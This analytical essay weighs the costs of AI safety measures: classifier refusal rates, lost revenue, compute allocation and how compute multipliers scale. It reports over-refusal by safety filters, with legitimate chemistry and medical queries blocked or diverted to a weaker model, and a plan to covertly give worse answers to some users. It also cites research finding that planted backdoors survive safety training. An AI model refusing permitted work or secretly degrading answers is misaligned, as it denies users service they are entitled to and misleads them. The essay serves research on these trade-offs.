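The overhead figure's largest omission is refusals of legitimate requests. The prototype that withstood Sharma and colleagues' public bug bounty refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, which would have made it useless as a product however little compute it used. The improved version, which screened only for chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. With the bug bounty's broader list of topics, which also covered biological, radiological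 and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 percent.

Anthropic describes the later refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. The drop is about a third when measured against the previous-generation system in Cunningham and colleagues' table, which had a refusal rate of 0.073 percent. The production system also refuses more than the two intermediate systems did.

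An average over all traffic doesn't show which requests are refused. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26 percent of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. On ordinary chats about chemistry, they blocked 3.4 percent of requests that the model itself had not refused. A research chemist would therefore have far more requests refused than the 0.38-point average suggests. Sharma and colleagues also found that, at equal robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors. A developer can therefore report a low overhead by using a small classifier that wrongly blocks more of its users' requests.

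Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that safety filters can become cheaper to run while restricting users more. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company had made its filtering much cheaper to run, yet the new model's filters were almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's. At first, even asking "What is protein?" made the system switch to a weaker model. According to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had said that fewer than 5 percent of sessions would trigger a switch to Claude Opus 4.8. But an immunologist complained that standard cancer terminology triggered it. If the weaker model is cheaper to run, every unnecessary switch reduces the measured overhead.

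Counting refusals can miss losses too. Anthropic originally planned to give worse answers, without telling users, to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models. Those requests would have counted as answered. After protests, it made the intervention visible.

Inference overhead also leaves out the work of building the safeguard. For the 2025 classifiers, that included generating training data, fine-tuning the models and running the bug bounty, which paid out $95,000 and took an estimated 4,720 hours of participants' time. Some of this work has to be repeated when attackers find new methods. Cunningham and colleagues had to redesign and retest the system after the earlier classifiers proved vulnerable to disguised answers.

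### Losses that sampling doesn't recover

Leike's measure assumes that enough compute will recover the lost performance. His own example of customers' preferences suggests a limit, although in that example the aligned model was the better one. People who compared answers to real users' prompts preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The larger model takes about 130 times as much compute per token. Leike thinks most customers would prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size even if OpenAI spent a lot of inference compute on the base model. Extra inference compute was a poor substitute for training the model to try to help.

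The best-of-n formula can understate the inference overhead of a safety constraint when the constrained model fails the same problems every time. The number of attempts needed grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose a constrained model always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40. Applied to its average score, the formula predicts that two attempts would raise it above 80 percent, but a thousand attempts would leave it at 60. Models trained on filtered data probably come close to this on the removed subject. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model was trained on very little medical text, so asking it a medical question many times would mostly produce more wrong answers. A selection step could raise its score on a multiple-choice test, where guesses are sometimes right, without giving it any medical knowledge.

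## Lost revenue and diverted compute

Lost revenue can be used to measure a loss that no amount of compute repairs. If a model was trained without medical text, drawing more samples from it won't produce the right answers to medical questions, but its developer can still estimate how much less customers will pay for it.

### The case for money

Companies set budgets, prices and release dates in money, so they can use a tax stated in dollars directly in those decisions. Dollars also let them add up different kinds of costs. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, for example, required chips, staff time and prize money, and blocked some legitimate requests. A figure in FLOP or months would leave out at least one of these.

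Converting an overhead percentage to dollars also shows whether it matters. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had an operating loss of $693 million. The operating loss is a better yardstick than the $80.7 billion net loss reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), because $72.4 billion of the net loss was an accounting charge. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to show that at most 27 percent of its compute spending served paying customers. That is at most $2.4 billion. An inference overhead of 23.7 percent on that spending, the figure for the 2025 classifiers,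 would cost up to $570 million, enough to nearly double the operating loss. An overhead of 1 percent, about what Anthropic reports for the later system, would cost up to $24 million.

For a one-off safety effort, the total cost can matter more than the percentage the alignment tax adds. Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that if humanity needs to find only one lasting solution to alignment, and AI systems do much of the research, the tax on those systems hardly matters unless the untaxed cost is already close to the most people could pay. The total only has to be less than they could raise in time.

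### Customers who can leave

Leike argues against high alignment taxes by considering several companies with equally capable pretrained models. If one company aligns its model in a way that weakens some ability, customers who need that ability have a reason to move to a rival. He thinks even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, because being 10 percent more expensive than competitors could lose a company many customers in the long run. The risk is greatest for models sold through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model, because those customers can switch easily.

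Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and attracted more users. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. The example makes it plausible that OpenAI lost users because of its safety measures, but it can't show how many.

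Evidence on prices suggests a milder effect, at least at first. Gan cites estimates that put the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model tokens just above one, meaning a 1 percent price rise cuts the number of tokens sold by slightly more than 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 10 percent price rise would cut tokens sold by about 10 percent and revenue by about 1 percent. Gan notes that customers may respond more strongly over time, and Leike's claim is about the long run, so the estimates and the claim could both be right.

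Leike expects some pressure against the tax even without competitors. Customers value a weaker model less, high development costs discourage investment, and each day of delay loses sales to people who would have paid for the unaligned model.

### What else the chips could have done

The opportunity cost of a resource is the value of the best alternative use its owner gives up. A chip that runs safety experiments could have been used to serve customers or help train the next model. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", says that demand has historically exceeded capacity, and buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments. In the short run, a chip moved to safety research therefore has to be taken from another use.

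If a chip would otherwise have served paying customers, the price Anthropic paid for it can greatly understate the tax. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion and spent at most $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in at least $6.70 on average. Diverting a dollar of compute might lose less revenue than that, because a company short of chips would sensibly turn away its least valuable requests first. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle, the opportunity cost is close to zero.

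Even inside a company, it is hard to establish how much compute goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three figures that developers should publish. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute for the AI-driven part of that work. Gan points out that the 6 percent relies on best-effort labels for a single week. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls the figures conservative and says compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

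Suppose research and development used $5 billion of compute over half a year. If 6 percent of that went to safety work, it would be $300 million at purchase price, but about $2 billion if the same chips could have earned the average $6.70 per dollar from customers. Some of either sum would not count as an alignment tax, because a developer would do some safety work anyway to make its product reliable.

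### Should customers or research give up the compute?

Gan examines where the compute should come from when a regulator wants more safety research. The model follows one developer through a period of rapid progress that takes 18 months at full speed and ends with AI that outperforms top experts. The developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe from then on. The regulator minimises that risk while limiting customers' loss of service to a set amount and the delay of any capability to 12 months.

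If the compute comes from the customers' share, new capabilities arrive on schedule but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. In the model, halving the research share delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because research speed rises with the square root of compute and compute keeps growing.

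The delay also has a safety benefit, because knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives. But the developer also spends longer exposed to the risks at each capability level. In Gan's baseline the benefit is larger, so taking compute from capability research lowers the risk 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers.

Which source of safety compute hurts customers less depends mainly on what happens to the research chips once the period ends. If they can all switch to serving customers at once, finishing a month later postpones a large improvement in service. If they can't, perhaps because the developer built them into facilities suited only to training, customers lose much less from the delay. The table gives Gan's figures for a developer that has already raised its safety share to 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers. The units come from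 an index of service, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Who gives up the compute | Service lost per unit of compute share moved | Risk reduction per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if all its chips later serve customers | 66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if none of them do | 37 | 0.111 |

In this baseline the two sources break even if customers will have 63.5 percent of all compute after the period ends. Above that share the compute should come from customers, and below it from research. The answer also depends on how much compute capability research uses at the start. If it already uses more than 64 percent, a cut causes so little delay that the compute should come from research, whatever happens to the chips later. If it uses less than 42 percent, the compute should always come from customers.

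According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from the 2026 figure that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that figure also includes compute for free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent, as Gan acknowledges.

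The model's numbers are assumptions. Its 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, for instance, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic says that demand exceeds its capacity and that its strategy prioritises frontier research. Gan infers that Anthropic values compute used for research more highly than the revenue the same compute would earn from customers. If so, lost sales understate what the company gives up when safety work takes chips from capability research.

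### How the price of compute changes the incentive

In Gan's model, the developer's stock of compute grows on a set schedule, whatever compute costs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead let competing developers buy as much compute as they want at a given price. Each developer splits its purchase between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. The results are

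p = B · X_p^β and s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ),

where p is performance and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The parameter θ represents the size of the safety tax. When it is positive, a more capable system takes more compute to make equally safe. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of everyone's total performance. It weighs the prize against its compute bill and the damage that a disaster would do to it.

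When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both purposes. Multiplying both purchases by a factor c multiplies the odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each developer halves its purchases. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to 0.84 times their old value, and an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster falls to 77 percent. If θ is 2, the odds rise 1.41-fold, and the chance rises to 85 percent. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

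Cheaper compute therefore doesn't always make developers more willing to pay the tax. It lets them do more safety work, but also build more capable systems, which need more safety work. If the tax is large enough, the added safety work doesn't keep up with the added capability.

A subsidy for a single developer also has mixed effects. A small one can reduce safety, but if it is large enough that rivals can no longer compete, the favoured developer can use its cheap compute to make its system very safe. This second result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, and it may fail if developers value more powerful AI for its own sake.

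Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many parameter values, and say their claims are not strict mathematical results. They also don't estimate θ for real systems. In the model, the price of compute can either raise or lower safety, but a government can't use the model to determine which effect today's price has.

### What a delayed release costs

Delaying a release for safety reasons is the most visible way to lose revenue. According to Gan, Anthropic says in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace. The Indian Express reports that the company also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

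Unaudited figures in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* give an idea of the stakes. They put the company's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $65 billion, or $5.4 billion a month. A matter of months earlier it had been $47 billion, or $3.9 billion a month. It is tempting to say that a one-month delay costs $5.4 billion, but a company that delays a new model keeps selling its old ones. The loss is

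revenue with the release on time − revenue with the release delayed.

Suppose new models had caused the whole rise in monthly revenue from $3.9 billion to $5.4 billion, and a safety delay had pushed that rise back by one month. The company would have earned $3.9 billion instead of $5.4 billion in that month, a loss of $1.5 billion, or little more than a quarter of the higher monthly revenue. If new models had caused only a third of the rise, the loss would have been $0.5 billion.

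The loss could also be larger if growth continued, because the company would reach every later revenue level a month late. If customers who accounted for 2 percent of revenue left for a rival during the delay and stayed away for a year, the company would lose another $1.3 billion. But a company that already sells all the compute it can spare gains little from a new model unless customers pay more for each unit of compute.

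Outsiders can't observe the difference between the two revenue paths, because only one of them happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and thinks it will probably pick up in the fourth. Revenue totals don't show how much of such a slowdown comes from a delayed model, a rival's product or a shortage of chips. The company has better evidence, such as waiting lists and sales after earlier launches, but it still has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. It may prefer a high estimate when arguing against regulation and a low one when reassuring investors.

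### Rivals, trust and other people's losses

The revenue lost to the same constraint on the same model depends on what rivals do. A month's delay may cost little if competitors release nothing new, but a great deal if one of them releases a better model in that time. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to do so. A company that expected to lose customers by slowing alone would take the same position, though it may give different reasons.

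Safety measures can also raise revenue, as customers' preference for InstructGPT suggests. Jensen and colleagues expect few people to buy a capable self-driving car that isn't safe. A delay can also prevent an expensive incident. If a one-month delay costs $1.5 billion but lowers the chance of a $20 billion incident by 5 percentage points, the expected saving is $1 billion and the net cost is $0.5 billion. A company can base the $1.5 billion on recorded revenue but has to guess the chance of an incident, so it is likely to give the cost more weight than the saving in its accounts.

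The developer's lost revenue can overstate or understate the cost to society. When a customer moves to an equally good rival, the developer loses revenue but the customer still gets the service, so society loses little. When no rival offers anything similar, customers who have to wait can lose more than the developer does, because many would have valued the service above its price. Lost revenue also omits harm to outsiders. The developers in Jensen and colleagues' model count only the damage that a disaster would do to themselves, so they can find the safety tax too expensive even when everyone together would gain from paying it. Gan's model measures lost services instead of lost revenue, which avoids counting a switch between companies as a loss, but the resulting index has no dollar value.

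## Does a compute multiplier hold across scales, baselines and benchmarks?

A company budgeting for a safety constraint often has to measure the compute multiplier on small models. It then assumes the multiplier will hold for a model thousands of times larger, against next year's baseline and on other tests. Critics of the unit dispute that assumption, and experiments support them.

Most of those experiments concern techniques that improve models. Their results apply directly to an alignment tax when a constraint forbids such a technique, because the tax is then the compute-equivalent gain that the developer forgoes.

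### One point on a curve

The MIT paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the gain from a new training recipe as a function of compute. If a model trained with the new recipe on compute C/f(C) matches one trained with the old recipe on compute C, the gain at that scale is f(C). If a constraint keeps a developer on the old recipe, the retained compute fraction is 1/f(C).

The team tested whether f stays constant by training Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were a leading architecture for language models before the Transformer. From every loss the researchers subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and they fitted a power law to the rest:

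L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α).

The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the remaining loss therefore takes about 1,700 times the compute with the Transformer and about 31,000 times with the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

Setting the two fitted losses equal gives the shape of f. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, so

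f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.72) = C^0.28.

The gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The LSTM needs about 100 times more compute to reach the harder loss than the easier one, and 100^0.28 is about 3.6, close to the measured rise in the gain from 7.9 to 29. If a safety rule had confined a company to LSTMs, its retained compute fraction would have been 0.13 at the easier loss and 0.03 at the harder one. At the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, the team estimates a gain of about 77, which would leave a fraction of 0.013.

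Some changes did keep a steady multiplier. The team also built a "Retro Transformer" by undoing four later refinements, including how the network encodes word position. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 with the refinements, so the two curves were nearly parallel. This is good evidence that a single multiplier measured on a small model may be good enough if a constraint rules out only refinements of this kind. But small differences in exponent add up over a long extrapolation. Taken at face value, these two exponents make the multiplier grow by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of 1.9 between 10^19 and 10^25 FLOP.

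The exponents are uncertain too. The team estimated the total gain from all the innovations it considered at 3,360 for 2023 compute budgets. When it changed the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 percent either way, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. It also found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and thinks better tuning could narrow the gap. Early measurements of a new safety constraint, such as an interpretable architecture, probably overstate its tax for the same reason, because developers have made only a few attempts at it but have tuned the standard Transformer for years.

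### Costs that a small test misses

Two recipes can also perform equally well at one scale and then separate. Kaplan scaling, a rule from 2020, tells developers to put most of their extra compute into a larger model. Chinchilla scaling, which followed in 2022, tells them to increase the model and its training text equally. The MIT team took the Chinchilla loss curve as correct and derived a formula for how much compute a developer wastes by following the older rule. The formula gives these values:

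| Training compute under the older rule (FLOP) | Compute multiplier | Retained compute fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 10^21 | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | 0.14 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 0.06 |

A company that tried the older rule at 10^19 FLOP would have concluded that the rule wasted no compute, but at 10^24 FLOP it would have wasted about 94 percent. These figures are calculated, not measured in training runs, and the larger ones assume that the Chinchilla curve holds at that scale.

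*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested three improvements that already help small models on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, and together they were worth about 3.5 times the compute. Josephson (2025), one of its co-authors, describes these experiments in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and estimates that improvements that need scale are worth 10 to 50 times the compute or more. The Transformer is the main example, and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is a smaller one. Researchers tested multi-query attention mainly on small models in 2019 and saw little benefit, but it became important once models were large enough to run short of memory. A safety constraint that ruled it out would have appeared to carry little or no alignment tax in 2019.

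The evidence behind this division is thin. The team tested one small model, measured only pretraining loss, and relied on earlier papers for results at larger scales. One of the three improvements, FlashAttention, saves running time without reducing the number of operations, according to the MIT team, so part of the 3.5 may reflect savings in chip time, not FLOP. Still, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also counts many past pretraining improvements as scale-dependent, meaning that they lower the loss by more, relative to earlier methods, when developers use more compute.

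A tax can also shrink with scale. Canale's review of earlier research lists a study in which training on human feedback somewhat reduced the capability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models of 13 and 52 billion on tests without worked examples. A developer that extrapolated from a 3-billion-parameter model would have predicted a loss for the larger models instead of a gain.

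### Adding a second constraint

The MIT team's results suggest that multiplying the taxes of two constraints overstates their combined tax. The team measured the gains from the four refinements separately, and their product implied that the Retro Transformer, which lacks all four, would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one. It needed only 1.33 times as much. For the full step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was the 7.9 given earlier. In both cases the product was about 2.7 times the measured figure.

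The size of the error depends on how the team estimates compute from its data. When it used individual training runs instead of the fitted curves, the measured gains were 2.7 and 5.9, which makes the first product much more accurate and the second somewhat less. The team explains the shortfall by analogy with a Ford Model T engine, which might perform even worse in a modern car than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates each part's importance. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that the combined gain from several post-training techniques falls well short of the product of their individual gains, but they had too few studies to check.

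If two constraints multiply the compute needed to match a baseline by 1.5 and 2.0, their joint multiplier may be below 3.0 when both rule out parts of the same recipe. It could also exceed 3.0. For example, a data filter shrinks the supply of training text, and an interpretable architecture may need more text than the baseline to catch up. The architecture's multiplier then depends on text that the filter has removed. Measuring the joint multiplier requires a training run with both constraints in place.

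### Progress against an old baseline

The choice of baseline can determine whether a tax seems to be growing. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, and the MIT team, drawing on other papers, credits them with about twice the training efficiency of dense Transformers. It then imagines a series of these models, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain stays at 2x every year when measured against dense Transformers, but grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, because Transformers' advantage over LSTMs widens as training compute increases.

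A company restricted to dense Transformers would therefore face a constant compute multiplier of 2, while the multiplier for a company restricted to LSTMs would grow more than elevenfold in five years, even if nobody invented anything new.

The same effect can make a tax seem to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a company is restricted to dense Transformers and reports each year how far its models are ahead of an LSTM baseline. The reported efficiency would rise quickly, while the mixture-of-experts models it can't build would stay as far ahead of its own models as before. Giving the baseline a date doesn't solve this. The company has to name the baseline recipe and replace it when a better one appears, because the tax is defined relative to the best unconstrained alternative.

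### The same training on different tests

Davidson and colleagues' estimates for InstructGPT vary widely by benchmark. On preference ratings, they estimate that training the model on example answers and then on people's preferences was worth more than 3,900 times the pretraining compute. On TruthfulQA and two sets of summarisation tasks, the gain was more than 130 times, because the version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the plain model with 175 billion. On many other language tests, there was little or no gain.

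The largest figure, a multiplier of more than 3,900, has the weakest support. It is the product of a gain of more than 30 from the first stage and a gain of more than 130 from the second. The factor of 130 already spans the whole range from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, so the product assumes that the first stage would still be worth 30 times the compute at the top of that range. A plain model 3,900 times the size of the smallest one would have had about 5 trillion parameters, and nobody had trained one to compare. The paper's main text doesn't explain why a footnote gives the product as 4 × 130 = 520 instead. The ratings also favour InstructGPT, because its second stage optimised for people's preferences.

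Even after a correction, the results would still vary between tests. If this training were treated as a safety constraint, it could appear to save an enormous amount of compute, make no difference or, on the datasets where scores fell, impose a tax. Davidson and colleagues found a similar spread for a technique that lets a model look up related text while it writes. It had a compute multiplier of about 43 on one dataset and gave almost no gain on two others.

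Part of the spread comes from the slope of the benchmark. The 3-point loss is a 1.6-fold tax if a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a tenfold tax if it adds 3, and a 1,000-fold tax if it adds 1. Slopes that low are likely on a test that the baseline has nearly mastered or that larger models are no better at. Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high gain may mean only that extra compute barely raises scores on that test, and the same is true of a very high tax.

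Researchers who introduce a technique are tempted to choose tests that exaggerate its benefit, whereas a company that reports its own safety tax has an incentive to make that tax look small. Even if it reports every score accurately, it can keep the multiplier low by choosing tests on which more compute still adds many points.

### When no amount of compute is enough

A constrained model whose performance levels off below the baseline's has no compute multiplier, and the MIT team notes that its function f can fail to exist for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues left some techniques out of their estimates for a similar reason. No plain language model can carry out a chemistry experiment, so comparing an agent that controls laboratory equipment with a larger plain model gives no meaningful multiplier.

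A multiplier can look ordinary for a long time before it ceases to exist. Suppose a constraint adds 0.1 to the loss and no amount of training removes it, perhaps because a filter took out text that the model can't do without. Take the MIT team's fitted curve for the modern Transformer as the baseline, so that the remaining loss at compute C is r = 86.2 · C^(−0.093). To catch up, the constrained model has to bring the part of its loss that training can reduce down to r − 0.1, so the multiplier is

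(1 − 0.1/r)^(−1/0.093).

| Baseline compute (FLOP) | Compute multiplier | Retained compute fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 10^21 | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| 10^24 | 11 | 0.14 |
| 10^26 | 49 | 0.06 |

Beyond about 4 × 10^31 FLOP, the baseline's loss is lower than the constrained model could reach with any amount of compute, so the multiplier doesn't exist. The retained compute fraction would still exist there, which makes it the safer number to publish. The team's models were far too small to support the lower rows as predictions, but the example still shows that a company that measures a multiplier of 1.8 on a small model can't tell from that measurement alone whether the multiplier would grow with scale or stay at 1.8.

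### How the effort of safety training grows

Canale studies the related question of how the burden of keeping a model safe changes with its size. He defines three measures of that burden: the number of failures that a fixed search finds, the data or compute needed to bring a failure rate under a target, and the alignment tax, which is the capability lost when the model meets that target. Like Leike, he allows the tax to be negative.

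For each type of failure, he fits the burden as a · N^α, where N is model size. If the developer's compute budget grows in proportion to N, safety takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

His two studies measure effort. The first reanalyses another group's data on Pythia language models of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which the group trained to classify text and then to resist adversarial attacks. The compute needed to cut attackers' success rate to 10 percent grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. This defence took about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03 percent for the largest, so applying the smallest model's percentage to the largest would have overestimated the compute tenfold. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only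 5, which may bias the exponent downwards. No model reached the target with a weaker method of adversarial training, so that method has no exponent.

The second study is a pilot in which Canale applied the same training method to Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the exponent for each type of failure he tried to correct, with intervals adjusted for multiple comparisons.

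| Failure | Exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Answers that favour power, wealth or survival, or resist correction | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with whatever view the user holds | 0.89, or 0.83 with two more runs at 72 billion | 0.52 to 1.27, or 0.52 to 1.15 |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known to the developer | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | none | none |

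A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. When the developer didn't know the phrase, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five sizes tested. Canale therefore classes only the first two failures as needing relatively less compute to correct as models grow, and leaves the others undetermined.

Even those two results are weaker than they first appear. Larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they started closer to the target. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.00. The exponents also rose when he left out the smallest models. The exponent for answers about power and wealth went from 0.48 over the whole range to 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

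Canale proves that we should expect such a rise if the burden is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. For example, let one part take 100 units of effort and grow as N^0.5, while another takes 1 unit and grows as N^1.2. When the model becomes 100 times larger, the total rises from 101 to about 1,250, which looks like an exponent of 0.55. A developer who extends that line over another hundredfold increase will expect about 15,500 units, but the actual total will be about 73,000, because the part that started small now makes up most of it.

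None of these exponents measures how an alignment tax scales. In both studies Canale required the model to stay within 2 points of its starting accuracy, on its own task for the classifiers and on MMLU for the Qwen models, so smaller losses of capability didn't count. A tiny effort can also come with a large tax, as in the *Safety Tax* experiments, where ten minutes of training nearly halved a model's average accuracy. The exponents all come from one preprint by a single author, who makes no claim about which of them hold for frontier models.

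### Publishing the curve

People who favour compute as the unit can meet most of these objections by publishing a curve instead of a single number. The curve would show the multiplier or the retained fraction at several amounts of compute, measured against a named baseline recipe, on tests chosen in advance and at a stated safety level. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar for improvements, with controlled runs with and without the technique on benchmarks specified beforehand. Canale's protocol calls for at least five model sizes spanning a factor of 100, and for reporting the slope between the two largest alongside the overall fit, so that readers can see whether the trend is bending.

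A company about to train a large model can afford these runs. Tests at a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the final compute add 11 percent of that compute for each recipe, or 22 percent for the constrained recipe and the baseline together, and leave only one tenfold step to extrapolate. If the multipliers were 1.4 at 10^22 FLOP, 1.6 at 10^23 and 1.8 at 10^24, a reader could expect about 2.0 at 10^25, whereas extrapolating from the smallest test alone would give 1.4.

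Estimating the exponent precisely is harder. Canale calculates that seven model sizes spanning a factor of 100 determine it to within 0.1 only if the burden at each size is accurate to about 16 percent. A test score that varies by a point between runs can miss that standard, because one point corresponds to a 17 percent change in compute even where a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points.

A company that still wants one figure for its budget or for a regulator can take the value at the scale it plans to use. If the constrained model never matched the baseline on some test, the accurate entry is "not reached", followed by the largest amount of compute the company tried.

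## Converting between units and where the verdicts reverse

A developer that has measured a compute multiplier at the scale it plans to use can convert it into months, and can do the same with an inference overhead. Each conversion divides by a growth rate that researchers know only roughly, but the results are good enough to show when two units rank the same pair of constraints in opposite orders.

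### From a compute multiplier to months

If each year developers use c times as much training compute and better algorithms make each operation a times as productive, effective compute grows by a factor of g = c · a per year.

Suppose a constrained model needs k times the compute to match the frontier. It then performs like a frontier model from the time when effective compute was k times smaller. Effective compute t years ago was g^(−t) of today's level, and setting g^(−t) equal to 1/k gives

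lag in years = ln k / ln g.

Training compute for large language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so g is 15. Ryan Greenblatt uses about the same figure in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. At that rate, a compute multiplier of 2 converts to a lag of 0.26 years (3 months), and a multiplier of 10 to 0.85 years (10 months).

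Because the formula takes a logarithm, every doubling of the multiplier adds the same 3 months of lag. A tenfold multiplier is five times as large as a twofold one, but its lag is only 3.3 times as long, or about 10 months. A company that can tolerate being ten months behind may therefore accept a multiplier that its training budget could not cover.

Suppose instead that shortages of chips or electricity prevent developers from adding training compute. Effective compute then grows only through better algorithms, so g falls to 3 and the same two multipliers convert to lags of about 8 and 25 months.

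On the day compute stopped growing, a model with a multiplier of 10 would still be ten months behind the frontier, because the frontier would have had a tenth as much effective compute ten months earlier. But its developer would need 25 months to reach that day's frontier through better algorithms alone. The lag depends on past growth and the catch-up time on future growth, so they are equal only while growth stays steady.

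The lag and the catch-up time also differ when the constrained and unconstrained recipes improve at different rates with scale. The lag then depends on the retained compute fraction, while the catch-up time depends on the multiplier. In the earlier invented case, with a retained fraction of 0.63 and a multiplier of 2.0, the model is 2 months behind at g = 15 and needs 3 months to catch up.

### How far the growth rate moves the answer

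The algorithmic part of g is the least reliable. Using a common scale for benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. They first measured how capability rises with compute within three families of Llama models, because the models in each family share a recipe. They then attributed to algorithms any frontier progress that the extra compute didn't explain. The two older families imply a yearly gain of 4 to 5 times. Compute seems to help Llama 3.1 less, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms and the estimate rises to 20. The researchers trust this figure least but found no strong reason to drop it.

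Other estimates vary just as widely. The Gradient Updates article from Epoch AI collects published figures from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its best estimate, which includes the later stages of training, is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The table shows the months of lag implied by several rates.

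| Yearly gain from algorithms | k = 2, compute grows fivefold | k = 10, compute grows fivefold | k = 2, compute frozen | k = 10, compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 39.9 |
| 3 times | 3.1 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 25.2 |
| 6 times | 2.4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| 50 times | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 7.1 |

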